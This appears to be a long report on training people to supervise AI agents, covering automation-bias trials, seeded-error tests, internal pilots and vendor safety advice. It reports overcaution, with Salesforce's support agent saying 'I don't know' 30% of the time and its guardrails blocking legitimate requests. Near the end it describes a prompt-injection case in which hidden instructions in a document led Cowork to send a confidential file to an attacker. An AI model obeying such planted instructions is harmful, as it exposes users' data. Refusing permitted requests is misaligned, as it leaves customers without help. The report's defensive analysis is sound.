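*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how AI use affects people's judgement of their own ability, and gives most weight to two experiments that Fernandes and colleagues published in 2026. The participants, 246 in the first experiment and 452 in the second, solved logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions. In the first experiment, people using a language model scored about three points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or vanished when people used the model. Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the polished output, which is weak evidence of how much they understood.

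That evidence is about using AI rather than learning how it works, but Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked at AI literacy directly in *Sure Enough to Share?*. In November 2025 they showed 973 US adults 18 short, silent videos each, half of them made by AI, and asked which were which. Participants got 62.5% right, and on average they overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher did better at the task but were also more overconfident. Xue and colleagues also cite an earlier study that linked self-reported AI literacy to overestimation.

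This doesn't show that courses make people overconfident. Nobody in the video study took a course, and the literacy scale was three self-report questions about detecting AI content. Someone who thinks well of her own abilities would score high on the scale and also predict that she would do well, whatever she had learned.

Overconfidence can also lead people to reject good advice. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to turn down AI recommendations they should have accepted. The office manager could make this mistake by throwing out a correct spreadsheet because she trusted her own rough estimate.

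People also seem to have a poor sense of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a patient case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the 94 students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had improved their rankings. Since every student heard the lecture, the exercise can't show whether the lecture helped.

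### Performance when the AI is right

The largest gains come from giving people a good model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan, run from December 2024 to May 2025. According to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognize its mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources, and the other half to use only the ordinary sources. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written patient cases. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

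Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about the same amount of time on each case.

LUMS's conclusion that access to AI is not enough and that training is essential may be true, but the trial did not test it, because doctors in both groups had the training. Comparing the trial with an earlier one does not show that the course helped, either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 physicians, and their summary of the trial mentions no AI course. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance (2 points, interval −4 to 8). However, these physicians had much less to gain from AI, since they scored 74% without it,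 compared with under 43% in Pakistan. They also had an older model. Either difference might explain the gap between the two trials, even if training contributed nothing.

Having access to a good model did not ensure that doctors made the best use of it. In the Lahore trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it (interval 5.5 to 17.5), so some of them must have overlooked or overruled good advice. Accepting all of the model's advice would have raised their average score, but they would have done worse in the 31% of cases where doctors outperformed the model. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed. Doctors need training that helps them recognize such cases.

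### Detection when the AI is wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on this problem, but it used GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. It randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of prompt engineering (the skill of wording requests to a model). On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing a new product, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it.

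The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Business Data Solutions, which summarizes the paper, reports that 84.5% of answers were correct without AI, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. Consultants who received the overview therefore still did worse than colleagues without AI.

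*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that when consultants used AI, the accuracy of their recommendations fell by 19 points but the perceived quality rose, so readers would not necessarily have suspected the wrong ones. Consultants who questioned, amended or used only parts of the model's suggestions did better than those who used it passively. But the consultants chose how to work, so those who did better may simply have been more careful.

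The paper came out in *Organization Science* in March 2026, as Digital Fluency notes, but it reports the original experiment, not a repeat with newer models. The closest later tests are in medicine and, unlike the consulting experiment, they don't compare trained and untrained people.

One of these came from the same Lahore group in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to spot them, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's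 *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which republishes the trial's registry entry.

The doctors who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who got some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the top-ranked diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

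These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points in the cases that included them. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect was probably larger still for doctors who read the recommendations.

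Part of the 14-point gap may come from a lack of help rather than misplaced trust. A doctor who spotted a flawed recommendation and ignored it still had to solve the case alone, while a doctor in the other group had a sound answer on the screen. In the earlier Lahore trial, doctors without a model scored only 42.6%. A third group with no recommendations would have shown how much of the gap came from the missing help.

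*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Participants were much more likely to make an accurate decision when the AI's advice was correct, but wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. Misplaced trust therefore probably contributed to the Lahore result too.

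The Lahore trial also had no untrained doctors to compare against, so it shows that automation bias can survive 20 hours of training, but not that the training had no effect. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30.

Experience in the field itself seems to give some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

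*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar result from a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists. Those who were further along in radiology had far lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. An employer may gain more by having someone who has processed claims for years supervise an expenses agent than by sending a newcomer on an AI course, but none of these experiments compared the two.

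### A signal next to each answer

In June 2026 the Lahore group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) posted the results of a trial that changed what doctors saw on the screen rather than how they were trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a behavioural nudge, a cue that steers people towards a choice without restricting them. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

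The trial reminded doctors in the nudge group of the model's limits by showing them ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light next to each recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

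The nudge group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The result is encouraging for such a simple change to the screen, but the true effect could be very small. The published summary gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't separate catching errors from accepting good advice. Because the doctors got the accuracy figure and the light together, the trial can't show which helped.

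The light might also do worse on real mistakes. The researchers wrote errors into otherwise competent recommendations, and another model may detect such errors easily. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a model with similar training may accept the same faulty reasoning, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. An office manager who uses a second model to check her agent's work faces the same problem, and would do better to choose one from a different company.

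The light points the user to particular cases, which suits someone with little time, but she depends on whoever provides it. If she switches to a product without one, she may be no better at finding errors than she was before she used it.

### What a course should measure

Course providers can test how well trainees supervise agents by planting mistakes, known as seeded errors, in the work they give them, much as Anthropic did with its swapped command. Completion rates, satisfaction surveys and quizzes on how language models work can't replace such a test. Self-reported caution can't either, because the two-week chatbot study found a gap between what people said and what they did.

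The Lahore and radiology studies suggest how to design a test with deliberate errors. A competent person in the field should be able to find the errors with the sources available, or good and poor supervisors will score equally badly. The errors should also be fairly rare. Half of the flawed group's recommendations in Lahore were wrong, and a supervisor who met that many errors at work would soon stop using the agent. Starting with a run of correct items, as the radiology study did, can bring the test closer to office conditions by giving people time to relax.

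The test should use new material and leave out the course's hints. Koch cites a field experiment with 994 students in which those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than other students once they worked without it. A trainee may likewise find every error in a classroom exercise because the instructor has just told her what to look for.

The provider also needs an untrained comparison group, which the physician trials did not have. A company can get one without denying anyone the course by drawing lots to decide which half of the staff trains first, then testing both halves before the second half starts.

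### Two trainees with the same score

Suppose an agent has processed 20 expense claims, and the trainer has planted errors in four of them. Ana and Ben each review the claims and accept or reject each one. Ana catches one of the errors and rejects one correct claim. Ben catches all four errors but also rejects four correct claims. The last column shows a colleague who accepts all 20 without reading them.

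| | Ana | Ben | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct claims rejected, out of 16 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Right decisions, out of 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 25% | 0% |

All three score 80%, so a course with an 80% pass mark would certify someone who checked nothing. The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. With one error in 20 claims, the colleague who reads nothing would score 95%.

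Ana let three errors through and raised one false alarm, while Ben let none through and raised four. Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the two results are equally good. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to recheck and a missed error takes 100 minutes to fix, Ana's mistakes take up 310 minutes and Ben's 40. For an agent that sorts newsletters, missed errors may do less harm than false alarms, and Ana's approach would then be better.

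A course should report detection and false alarms together. Someone who rejected half the claims at random would catch two of the four errors on average, twice as many as Ana, but would also reject eight correct claims. Xue and colleagues address this problem in their video study by measuring both sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two kinds of item apart, and the response criterion, which is how readily she gives one answer rather than the other. A frightening lecture on AI errors might change only the criterion. A simple check is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives 75 points for Ben, 19 for Ana, and zero for both the random rejecter and the colleague who accepts everything.

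The trainer could also ask trainees how sure they are of each decision, but accurate confidence doesn't show that a trainee can catch errors. Ana accepted 18 claims, and 15 of them were correct. If she had said she was 83% sure of each, her confidence would have matched her results almost perfectly, even though she missed three of the four errors.

Four errors are too few to judge one person by. Someone who catches half of all errors on average has a one-in-16 chance of catching all four and the same chance of catching none. Longer tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. In the video study, each person judged 18 videos, and the scores had a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points. If everyone had been equally good, luck alone would have produced one of about 11.4.

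Results for a whole class are more dependable than results for one person. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a course raises error detection from 30% to 50%, a provider needs roughly 23 trained and 23 untrained people with four errors each, which gives each group about 90 chances to catch an error. In practice the provider would need more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

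### Testing again after some months

Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session as the tutorial and call for longer studies to find out whether its effect lasts. The Lahore trials also tested each doctor only once. How long any improvement in detection lasts is therefore unknown, and an employer that pays for a course has to find out for itself.

A retest after three to six months would measure more than what the office manager has forgotten. By then she may have seen her agent handle several hundred claims correctly and come to trust it, as the radiologists trusted their suggestions after ten good ones. Or she may have learned from daily use where it tends to go wrong. The vendor may also have replaced the model, making the errors she learned to look for rare and introducing others. The retest should include kinds of error the course did not cover.

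The employer should also give the retest to untrained colleagues with similar experience of the agent, since practice alone may have improved everyone. If it assigned places on the course by lot, it can wait until after the retest to train the second half. If the trained group no longer does better, a short refresher may be worth trying, but the employer would have to test that too.

The most realistic retest plants a few errors in ordinary work, when nobody expects an exam. Staff should agree to this beforehand without knowing the dates. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and correct every one before the company pays the claims.

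## Training staff by using a tool internally before selling it

A company that plans to sell an agent can have its own staff supervise it first. The staff get practice, and the company finds some of the agent's faults before a customer does. Software companies call this dogfooding, or being "customer zero". Microsoft assigns this job to its internal IT organisation, which it describes as the company's "first and best users" of new technology, responsible for confirming that products are ready for business.

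Most accounts of the practice come from the companies that used it. These companies tend to report how many staff took part and how much time they saved, but rarely how many faults they found. None of the accounts below includes a test of whether staff became better supervisors.

Suppose the office manager works for a travel company that wants to sell customers the agent that booked her trip to Lisbon. The company could go through six stages: staff practice on dummy data, a small group does real but reversible work with the agent, staff who know the job write test cases, the company logs failures, it sets a rule for deciding whether to release the agent, and then it offers the agent to customers. Microsoft has described most of these stages, and Salesforce and two banks have described some.

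### Dummy data and a small group

For the first week, the office manager works with an invented inbox, invented travellers and a payment card with no money behind it. She can tell the agent to overspend and see whether the spending limit stops it, press stop halfway through a booking, and compare the agent's report with what it actually did. She learns what its mistakes look like while they are harmless. Her trial also shows the company which instructions people misunderstand, and whether the limits still work when someone other than the engineer who set them uses the agent.

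The practice system has to be separate from the live one. Lemkin wrongly assumed that his database was set up this way. At Microsoft, a development team must confirm to an internal security council that its development and test environments contain no live company data.

Invented data is tidier than real data, so a small group should then try the agent on real tasks that someone can undo. The travel company might let the agent draft itineraries and place free 24-hour holds on seats, while a person makes every payment. Staff learn how well the agent handles their own messy files, and the company finds out what its invented examples left out.

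DBS, Singapore's largest bank, chose a task of this kind for its own bankers. Its agents draft credit memos, which assess companies that want to borrow, and the bankers then do further research and refine the drafts. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the bank tried the agents with 150 employees before giving them to about 1,500. An error in a draft is easy to fix if a banker catches it, but a missed one may contribute to a bad loan.

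Messages to other people are hard to take back. Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, that the manager in charge of the platform set its automated review not to approve emails or chat messages.

Microsoft's best-documented case is its Employee Self-Service Agent, which answers staff questions about things like leave and benefits and can carry out some requests, such as booking time off. Microsoft tested it on 100 employees in the United Kingdom, where its HR information was in particularly good shape. This helped the pilot start smoothly, but it also meant that the agent was tested under favourable conditions. When expanding the agent, Microsoft had to deal with HR data spread across more than 100 systems.

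The CHRO Association's *AI Case Study* describes a pilot that started with HR employees. They were well placed to recognize a wrong answer, but they also knew the official names of policies and benefits, which other employees might not use in their questions.

### Test cases and a log of failures

Staff who know the job can write questions with known answers. In Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance*, subject specialists supply "golden prompts", each with an expected answer. The prompts cover the 20 or so topics behind up to 80% of employees' questions, plus some unusual cases.

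At the travel company, the office manager might write a test case in which a customer has married and wants her new surname on her ticket. One airline changes it free of charge and another requires a new booking. The office manager knows this from years of phone calls, and it may not be written down anywhere the agent can read. Writing the case makes her decide what a correct answer is before she sees the agent's. It also gives the company a record of what she knows and a test it can repeat whenever engineers change the agent.

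A set built mostly from common questions can miss the most serious ones. Few customers ask how to get home after a death in the family, but a wrong answer would hurt them far more than a wrong baggage allowance. So staff should also write cases from the worst calls they remember.

Microsoft describes two changes that show what such work can lead to. Before announcing a policy on returning to the office, it used Copilot to combine its verified HR material on the subject into one document for the agent. User satisfaction on that topic rose from 85% to 98%, by Microsoft's own count. This is weaker evidence than a rise in accuracy, since an employee who asks about a policy usually doesn't know whether the answer is right. Microsoft also moved the agent to a tool that let the company prepare set responses to particular phrases. It used these for sensitive questions, such as how an employee's pay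 compares with others', where a varying answer could break the rules.

Once people use the agent on real work, the company needs a record of what goes wrong. The travel company's log might include these entries:

| Task | What went wrong | Who noticed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel in Lisbon | The agent chose a hotel of the same name in Porto | The supervisor, before payment | The agent must show the address on a map |
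| Draft a refund for a cancelled tour | The amount was in dollars instead of euros | The finance department, nine days later | The software rejects a refund in a different currency from the payment |
| Rearrange a pick-up | The agent emailed the driver without asking | The driver | Engineers remove its permission to send |

The company should log each fault and who noticed it. If finance and the drivers find most of them, the supervisors are missing faults they were supposed to catch. The Porto booking belongs in the log even though nobody lost money. Staff can use the log to learn from colleagues' mistakes as well as their own, and engineers can use it to see which faults return after a supposed fix.

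People can report only what they notice, so the company also needs an automatic record of what the agent did. Garner's platform manager told Vorwerck that it would be very dangerous to let everyone build their own workflows without such a record. Microsoft collects in-product comments, survey answers, support incidents and usage data, and passes the problems it identifies to the product's developers. Its guide does not give the number of problems it found.

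### What staff find and what engineers find

In 2025 Anthropic interviewed employees who used Claude Code heavily, including lawyers, designers and a one-person marketing team. The lawyers had built prototypes, such as a "phone tree" for directing colleagues to the right lawyer. They also raised security concerns about connecting the agent deeply to other systems, and called for compliance tools to keep up. A lawyer is more likely than an engineer to ask whose data will pass through such a connection and whether the company has the right to use it that way.

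Engineers contributed knowledge that other staff lacked. Anthropic's data engineers showed finance employees how to describe a task in a plain text file. Claude Code then carried out the task, from querying a dashboard to producing a spreadsheet. For sensitive data, the engineers recommended a particular kind of connection instead of a command-line tool because it gave them more control over what the agent could reach. A finance employee would have no reason to notice the difference, since the spreadsheet would be the same either way.

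The designers found it difficult to set up the software and its permissions, and advised others to have engineers do it. They also told the agent, in standing instructions, that they had little coding experience and needed small changes with detailed explanations. Engineers remarked that designers were making large changes to state management, the part of a program that keeps track of what has happened so far. Anthropic presents this as a success, and it may be one, but such changes can affect screens that a designer doesn't think to check.

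Some faults take both HR and engineering knowledge to fix. Microsoft's agent relies on consistent labels and permissions to work out which policy applies to which employee. If a missing country label led it to give someone in London the American parental leave allowance, an engineer might not notice the mistake. An HR specialist would notice it immediately, but might need an engineer to find the cause.

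According to Anthropic (2026), the marketer Austin Lau had never written code and had to look up how to open a terminal. He followed a guide that a colleague had posted for non-technical staff, and a week later he had built two workflows. Anthropic does not report how many people tried the guide and gave up.

The two accounts of his work also give different time savings. The headline of the 2026 account says that creating ads went from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, while the earlier interviews say that writing ad copy went from two hours to 15 minutes. These may be different tasks, but neither figure measures how many of the ads were wrong. A group of Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Code got a small or medium-sized feature right on the first attempt about a third of the time, which is more useful for a supervisor to know.

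Claude Code was already on sale when Lau learned to use it, so his experience predated only Cowork's release. According to Fortune, Anthropic made Cowork after users pointed out that Claude Code could do more than programming, so not all the lessons came from staff.

### How much practice staff get

*Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (Bloomberg, November 2025) reports that Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, had about 7,000 employees test an assistant that can plan and carry out payments for customers. Retail Banker International, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of trials at 12,000, an average of about 1.7 per employee. The bank saw how a wide range of people phrase their requests, but at that rate few employees can have learned where the assistant tends to go wrong.

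The bank's telephone staff got more practice with Athena, an internal search tool. Hundreds of customer support employees helped to test and correct it, and 21,000 employees used it for 2.1 million searches in 2025, according to FF News. They averaged about 100 searches each, in work they already understood. The average search time fell from 59 seconds to about 20. However, Athena only finds information, so its users did not practise approving or stopping actions.

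Lloyds announced training for all 67,000 employees in January 2026, after the trial of the assistant had started. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank to train all staff on artificial intelligence* reports that everyone will begin with a module on responsible, safe and ethical use, and that the bank wants them to be "confident, capable, and responsible" users by the end of the year. Completing the module won't show that staff can catch an agent's errors. To measure that, the bank would need to test them with planted errors.

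Microsoft considers formal training unnecessary for its self-service agent because people can ask questions in plain language. To increase use, it ran a campaign of workshops, short lessons and newsletters, and had managers set an example. Such a campaign can get people to try the agent without teaching them when to doubt it.

Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that most companies teach staff how to get more out of AI but neglect to teach them how to oversee it. They work for a firm that advises executives on working with AI, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. A company that introduces its agent to staff as a new colleague may therefore make them worse at testing it.

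### Deciding whether to release

The travel company should write its rule for releasing the agent before it sees the results. The rule might be that the agent has completed 3,000 tasks since its last significant change without paying the wrong person or showing one customer another customer's details. Someone outside the sales department should apply it. Staff learn which failures the company considers serious and that their reports can delay a launch, and managers find out whether they will accept the delay.

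Microsoft's main target for its agent was to have 40% of problems resolved without a support ticket. The company also tracked satisfaction, speed, reliability and savings. These figures help show whether the agent is useful. But an employee who believes a wrong answer doesn't open a ticket either, so a company could meet the target with an agent that misleads people.

In an earlier announcement, Microsoft said that employees using the agent were 25% more likely to get an accurate response than with its existing systems. That could mean accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, which would leave one answer in four wrong, or from 76% to 95%, which would leave one in 20 wrong.

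Even a rule based on failures gives weaker assurance than it seems to. If staff complete 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. This is the highest rate that the result doesn't make implausible by the usual standard. At that rate, the chance of no serious failures in 3,000 tasks would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. In general, the bound after n tasks without a serious failure is the rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

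A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 serious failures in a million customer tasks. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 tasks are too few to show that.

| Tasks completed without a serious failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The Lloyds figure of 12,000 is the number of times staff tried the assistant, not the number of times it failed. A single serious failure in 3,000 tasks would raise the upper bound on the serious failure rate to about 0.16%, or about 1,600 failures per million tasks.

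The calculation assumes that customers' tasks resemble the staff's. If only 100 of the 3,000 tasks involved a payment, the bound for payments alone is 3%, as in the table's top row. A travel company whose staff mostly asked about baggage would know very little about how the agent handles money. The company should set a minimum number of tasks for each kind of action that could do serious harm.

It also assumes that the tasks are independent. Sixty people who each try the same 50 bookings produce 3,000 tasks, but they learn much less than they would from 3,000 different bookings.

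The upper bound also holds only if the staff noticed every serious failure. In the HAT-Lab experiment, people noticed something odd in only a quarter of manipulated tasks, even when a warning interrupted them. If staff noticed a quarter of serious failures, 3,000 tasks without a report would put the upper bound on the rate of serious failures at about 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million tasks. They would probably notice a missing payment more often than that and a quiet disclosure of data less often. The company would get a better idea of how much its staff miss by closely checking a random sample of tasks.

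The travel company has to sell the same agent its staff tested. Strictly, the count restarts when engineers replace the model or connect a new data source, but restarting it after every small correction would be impractical. Microsoft repeats its security and compliance reviews whenever it adds a data source or a connection. The travel company could do the same, rerun the staff's test cases, and restart the count only after larger changes.

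### How staff differ from customers

An employee who gets stuck can ask the engineer who built the agent. If he fixes her problem in two minutes, they may not think to log it, but a customer with the same problem might lose a booking. For a week, the company could limit some staff to the support that customers will get.

Staff also have reasons to want the product to succeed. Microsoft gave its agent to the sales organisation early, partly so that salespeople could show it to customers. Salespeople who demonstrate a product soon learn which questions it answers well, and they have little reason to ask the others in front of a buyer. People who did not build the product and will not sell it, such as new employees or paid outsiders, are likely to test it more critically.

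How the company presents the tool can affect the results too. Microsoft told employees that its agent was an "early preview", to avoid disappointment when it couldn't handle a request. Paying customers may be less forgiving. Microsoft also plans to remove the central email address staff use for HR questions, so that they turn to the agent first. After that, heavy use of the agent will be weaker evidence that people prefer it.

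After some months, staff know the agent's quirks. The office manager has learned to write "12 May" because the agent once read 12/5 as 5 December, and she no longer remembers that this was a fault. New testers would type 12/5, so every few weeks the company should watch someone use the agent for the first time.

The largest gap in an internal pilot is that it includes few attackers. The travel company's staff have no reason to hide instructions in a hotel review or pose as another traveller, and limiting the pilot to employees keeps out most people who do. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who finds wording that works can repeat it thousands of times. An agent could complete three thousand ordinary tasks without a failure and still fail against the first serious attack. Specialists therefore have to attack the agent on purpose, and Microsoft recommends such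 "red team" tests.

### The first customers

Staff can't fully stand in for customers, so a cautious release begins with a few customers. Salesforce, which sells business software, calls itself "customer zero" for its Agentforce agents, but it tried its support agent directly on visitors to its help site. It began with about 10% of the site's traffic, in English, and only with logged-in customers. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that the agent had about 126 conversations in the first week, so he and his team could read each one.

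The agent later handled 45,000 conversations a week. If each took two minutes to read, reading them all would occupy about 40 full-time employees for 1,500 hours in total. A company should therefore use the early weeks, when it can still read everything, to work out which conversations it will need to sample later.

Customers also revealed that the agent was too cautious. ZenML's *Scaling AI Agents Across Enterprise Sales and Customer Service Operations*, a secondary summary of Salesforce's experience, reports that the agent at one point answered "I don't know" 30% of the time, and that its guardrails, the rules restricting its behavior, blocked legitimate requests. Employees who know how to phrase a question might rarely run into either problem. Salesforce says in *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* that it learned the agent gave better answers with well-chosen content than with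 more content.

Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* reports that the agent had more than 500,000 conversations in six months and resolved over 84% of the questions it received. If that share held for conversations, up to 80,000 would be left unresolved. Support staff who take these over learn which customer questions nobody in the company had thought to test, and can add them to the test cases. The company learns how much its customers' tasks differ from its staff's, and therefore how reliable its internal count was.

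Lloyds planned to offer its payment assistant to all its app customers in 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI*. In April it began testing a separate investment guidance tool on a small group of customers. Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* reports that Lloyds is one of eight institutions in a live testing programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. The programme covers AI that gives customers "targeted support", which is help that stops short of full financial advice. Few sellers of office agents have a regulator involved in their tests, so most would have to pay for an outside check.

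## What customers are warned about and what the law requires

Staff who test an agent before its release can ask the engineer who built it what is safe. A customer usually gets a help page and some settings, and the page may warn her that she is responsible for whatever the agent does. If she uses the agent for an employer in the European Union, the employer has legal duties too. A law that took effect in July 2026 softened the training duty and postponed the oversight duties.

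### Anthropic's advice to Cowork users

In November 2026, Anthropic's safety page for Cowork gave ten numbered pieces of advice and a shorter list of ways to reduce risk. Users can follow some of this advice by making a choice before the task starts, but to follow the rest they have to judge software or recognize an attack. The table sorts the main points by what users must do to follow them, with ratings that are not Anthropic's.

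| Advice | What the user needs | Can a layperson follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep financial documents, passwords and personal records away from the agent | To know where these files are | Yes |
| Block banking, healthcare and dating apps when the agent controls the screen | To know which apps hold private information | Yes |
| Don't schedule tasks that send messages or buy things | To recognize such tasks | Yes |
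| Install only verified extensions from Anthropic's directory | To check where an extension comes from | Yes |
| Approve actions manually when mistakes would be hard to undo | To know what is reversible, and to read every prompt | Partly |
| Give internet access only to trusted sites | To judge the site's owner and anything strangers can post there | Partly |
| Evaluate the permissions an extension requests | Software knowledge | Rarely |
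| Monitor for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" | To know how the agent normally works and what an attack looks like | Rarely |

The first four rows limit what the agent can reach or do, so they help even if the user never notices an attack. They also leave the user with more to do. Anthropic strongly advises against using Cowork's browser tools for anything that involves sensitive information. An office manager who follows this advice would let the agent compare flights to Lisbon, then enter the passport and card details herself.

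Anthropic's page warns about sensitive information in local files and in the browser, and gives reading an email inbox as an ordinary example of what Cowork can do. But her inbox is a harder case because it holds the payroll spreadsheet and the auditors' letters as attachments. Even if she kept the agent out of every folder on her computer, connecting her email would still expose those documents.

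Some of the advice raises questions that the office manager can't answer alone. Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens, and Anthropic asks people whose employer manages their computer to consider whether the access they have granted is appropriate. Whether it is appropriate may depend on a client contract she has never read, so she should ask before she connects the folder.

Governments have also begun to warn users. On 6 November 2026, Singapore's cyber and digital agencies issued an advisory on personal AI agents. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that "you cannot treat them like human assistants" by giving the agents the same broad access and implicit trust. Summer Yue's experience supports this advice over Anthropic's suggestion to build trust gradually, as with a new colleague.

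### Willison's objection and Anthropic's reply

On the day Anthropic launched Cowork, Willison objected to the last row of the table because he thought it unfair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for signs of prompt injection. He still called Anthropic's warnings honest, since a vendor can filter out many attacks but can't guarantee that it will stop every future one.

PromptArmor, an AI security firm, made the same objection that week, after showing that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork send a user's confidential file to an attacker. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, the firm argued that people without technical knowledge should not be expected to detect such an attack. It also pointed out that Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organize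 their desktops, where many people keep such files. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, but anyone can check that Anthropic's advice was contradictory.

Willison's first session shows why the demand is hard to meet. He could recognize the odd file path in the trace as harmless only because he knew how a sandbox isolates an agent from the rest of a computer. An office manager watching for anything suspicious would probably have missed the path or stopped a safe task because of it. People in the HAT-Lab experiment missed most manipulations even when a warning interrupted them.

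Security Boulevard reports that Anthropic's answer is to let users choose which folders and connected services the agent sees. This helps, because a person who can't recognize an attack can still decide not to connect her bank. But she has to connect something for the agent to be useful, and the choice protects her only if she understands what each connection exposes. Even Crane, who runs a software company, did not know what his own token allowed.

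Anthropic's page also lists warning signs a layperson can watch for, such as the agent opening unfamiliar websites, changing the subject, or asking for sensitive information without a reason. But the agent that recommended the hotel with hidden instructions on its page would have shown none of them, because visiting hotel pages was its task.

The same page makes the user responsible for everything the agent does on her behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks that run while she is asleep. She is also responsible for following other websites' rules on automated access, which few people who ask an agent to compare hotels will have read.

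A supervisor can be responsible for an agent's results even if she can't check every step, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite although nobody expects her to predict every one. But holding the supervisor responsible is fair only if she can keep the possible damage small, and for that she needs clear limits on what the agent can access more than advice on spotting attacks.

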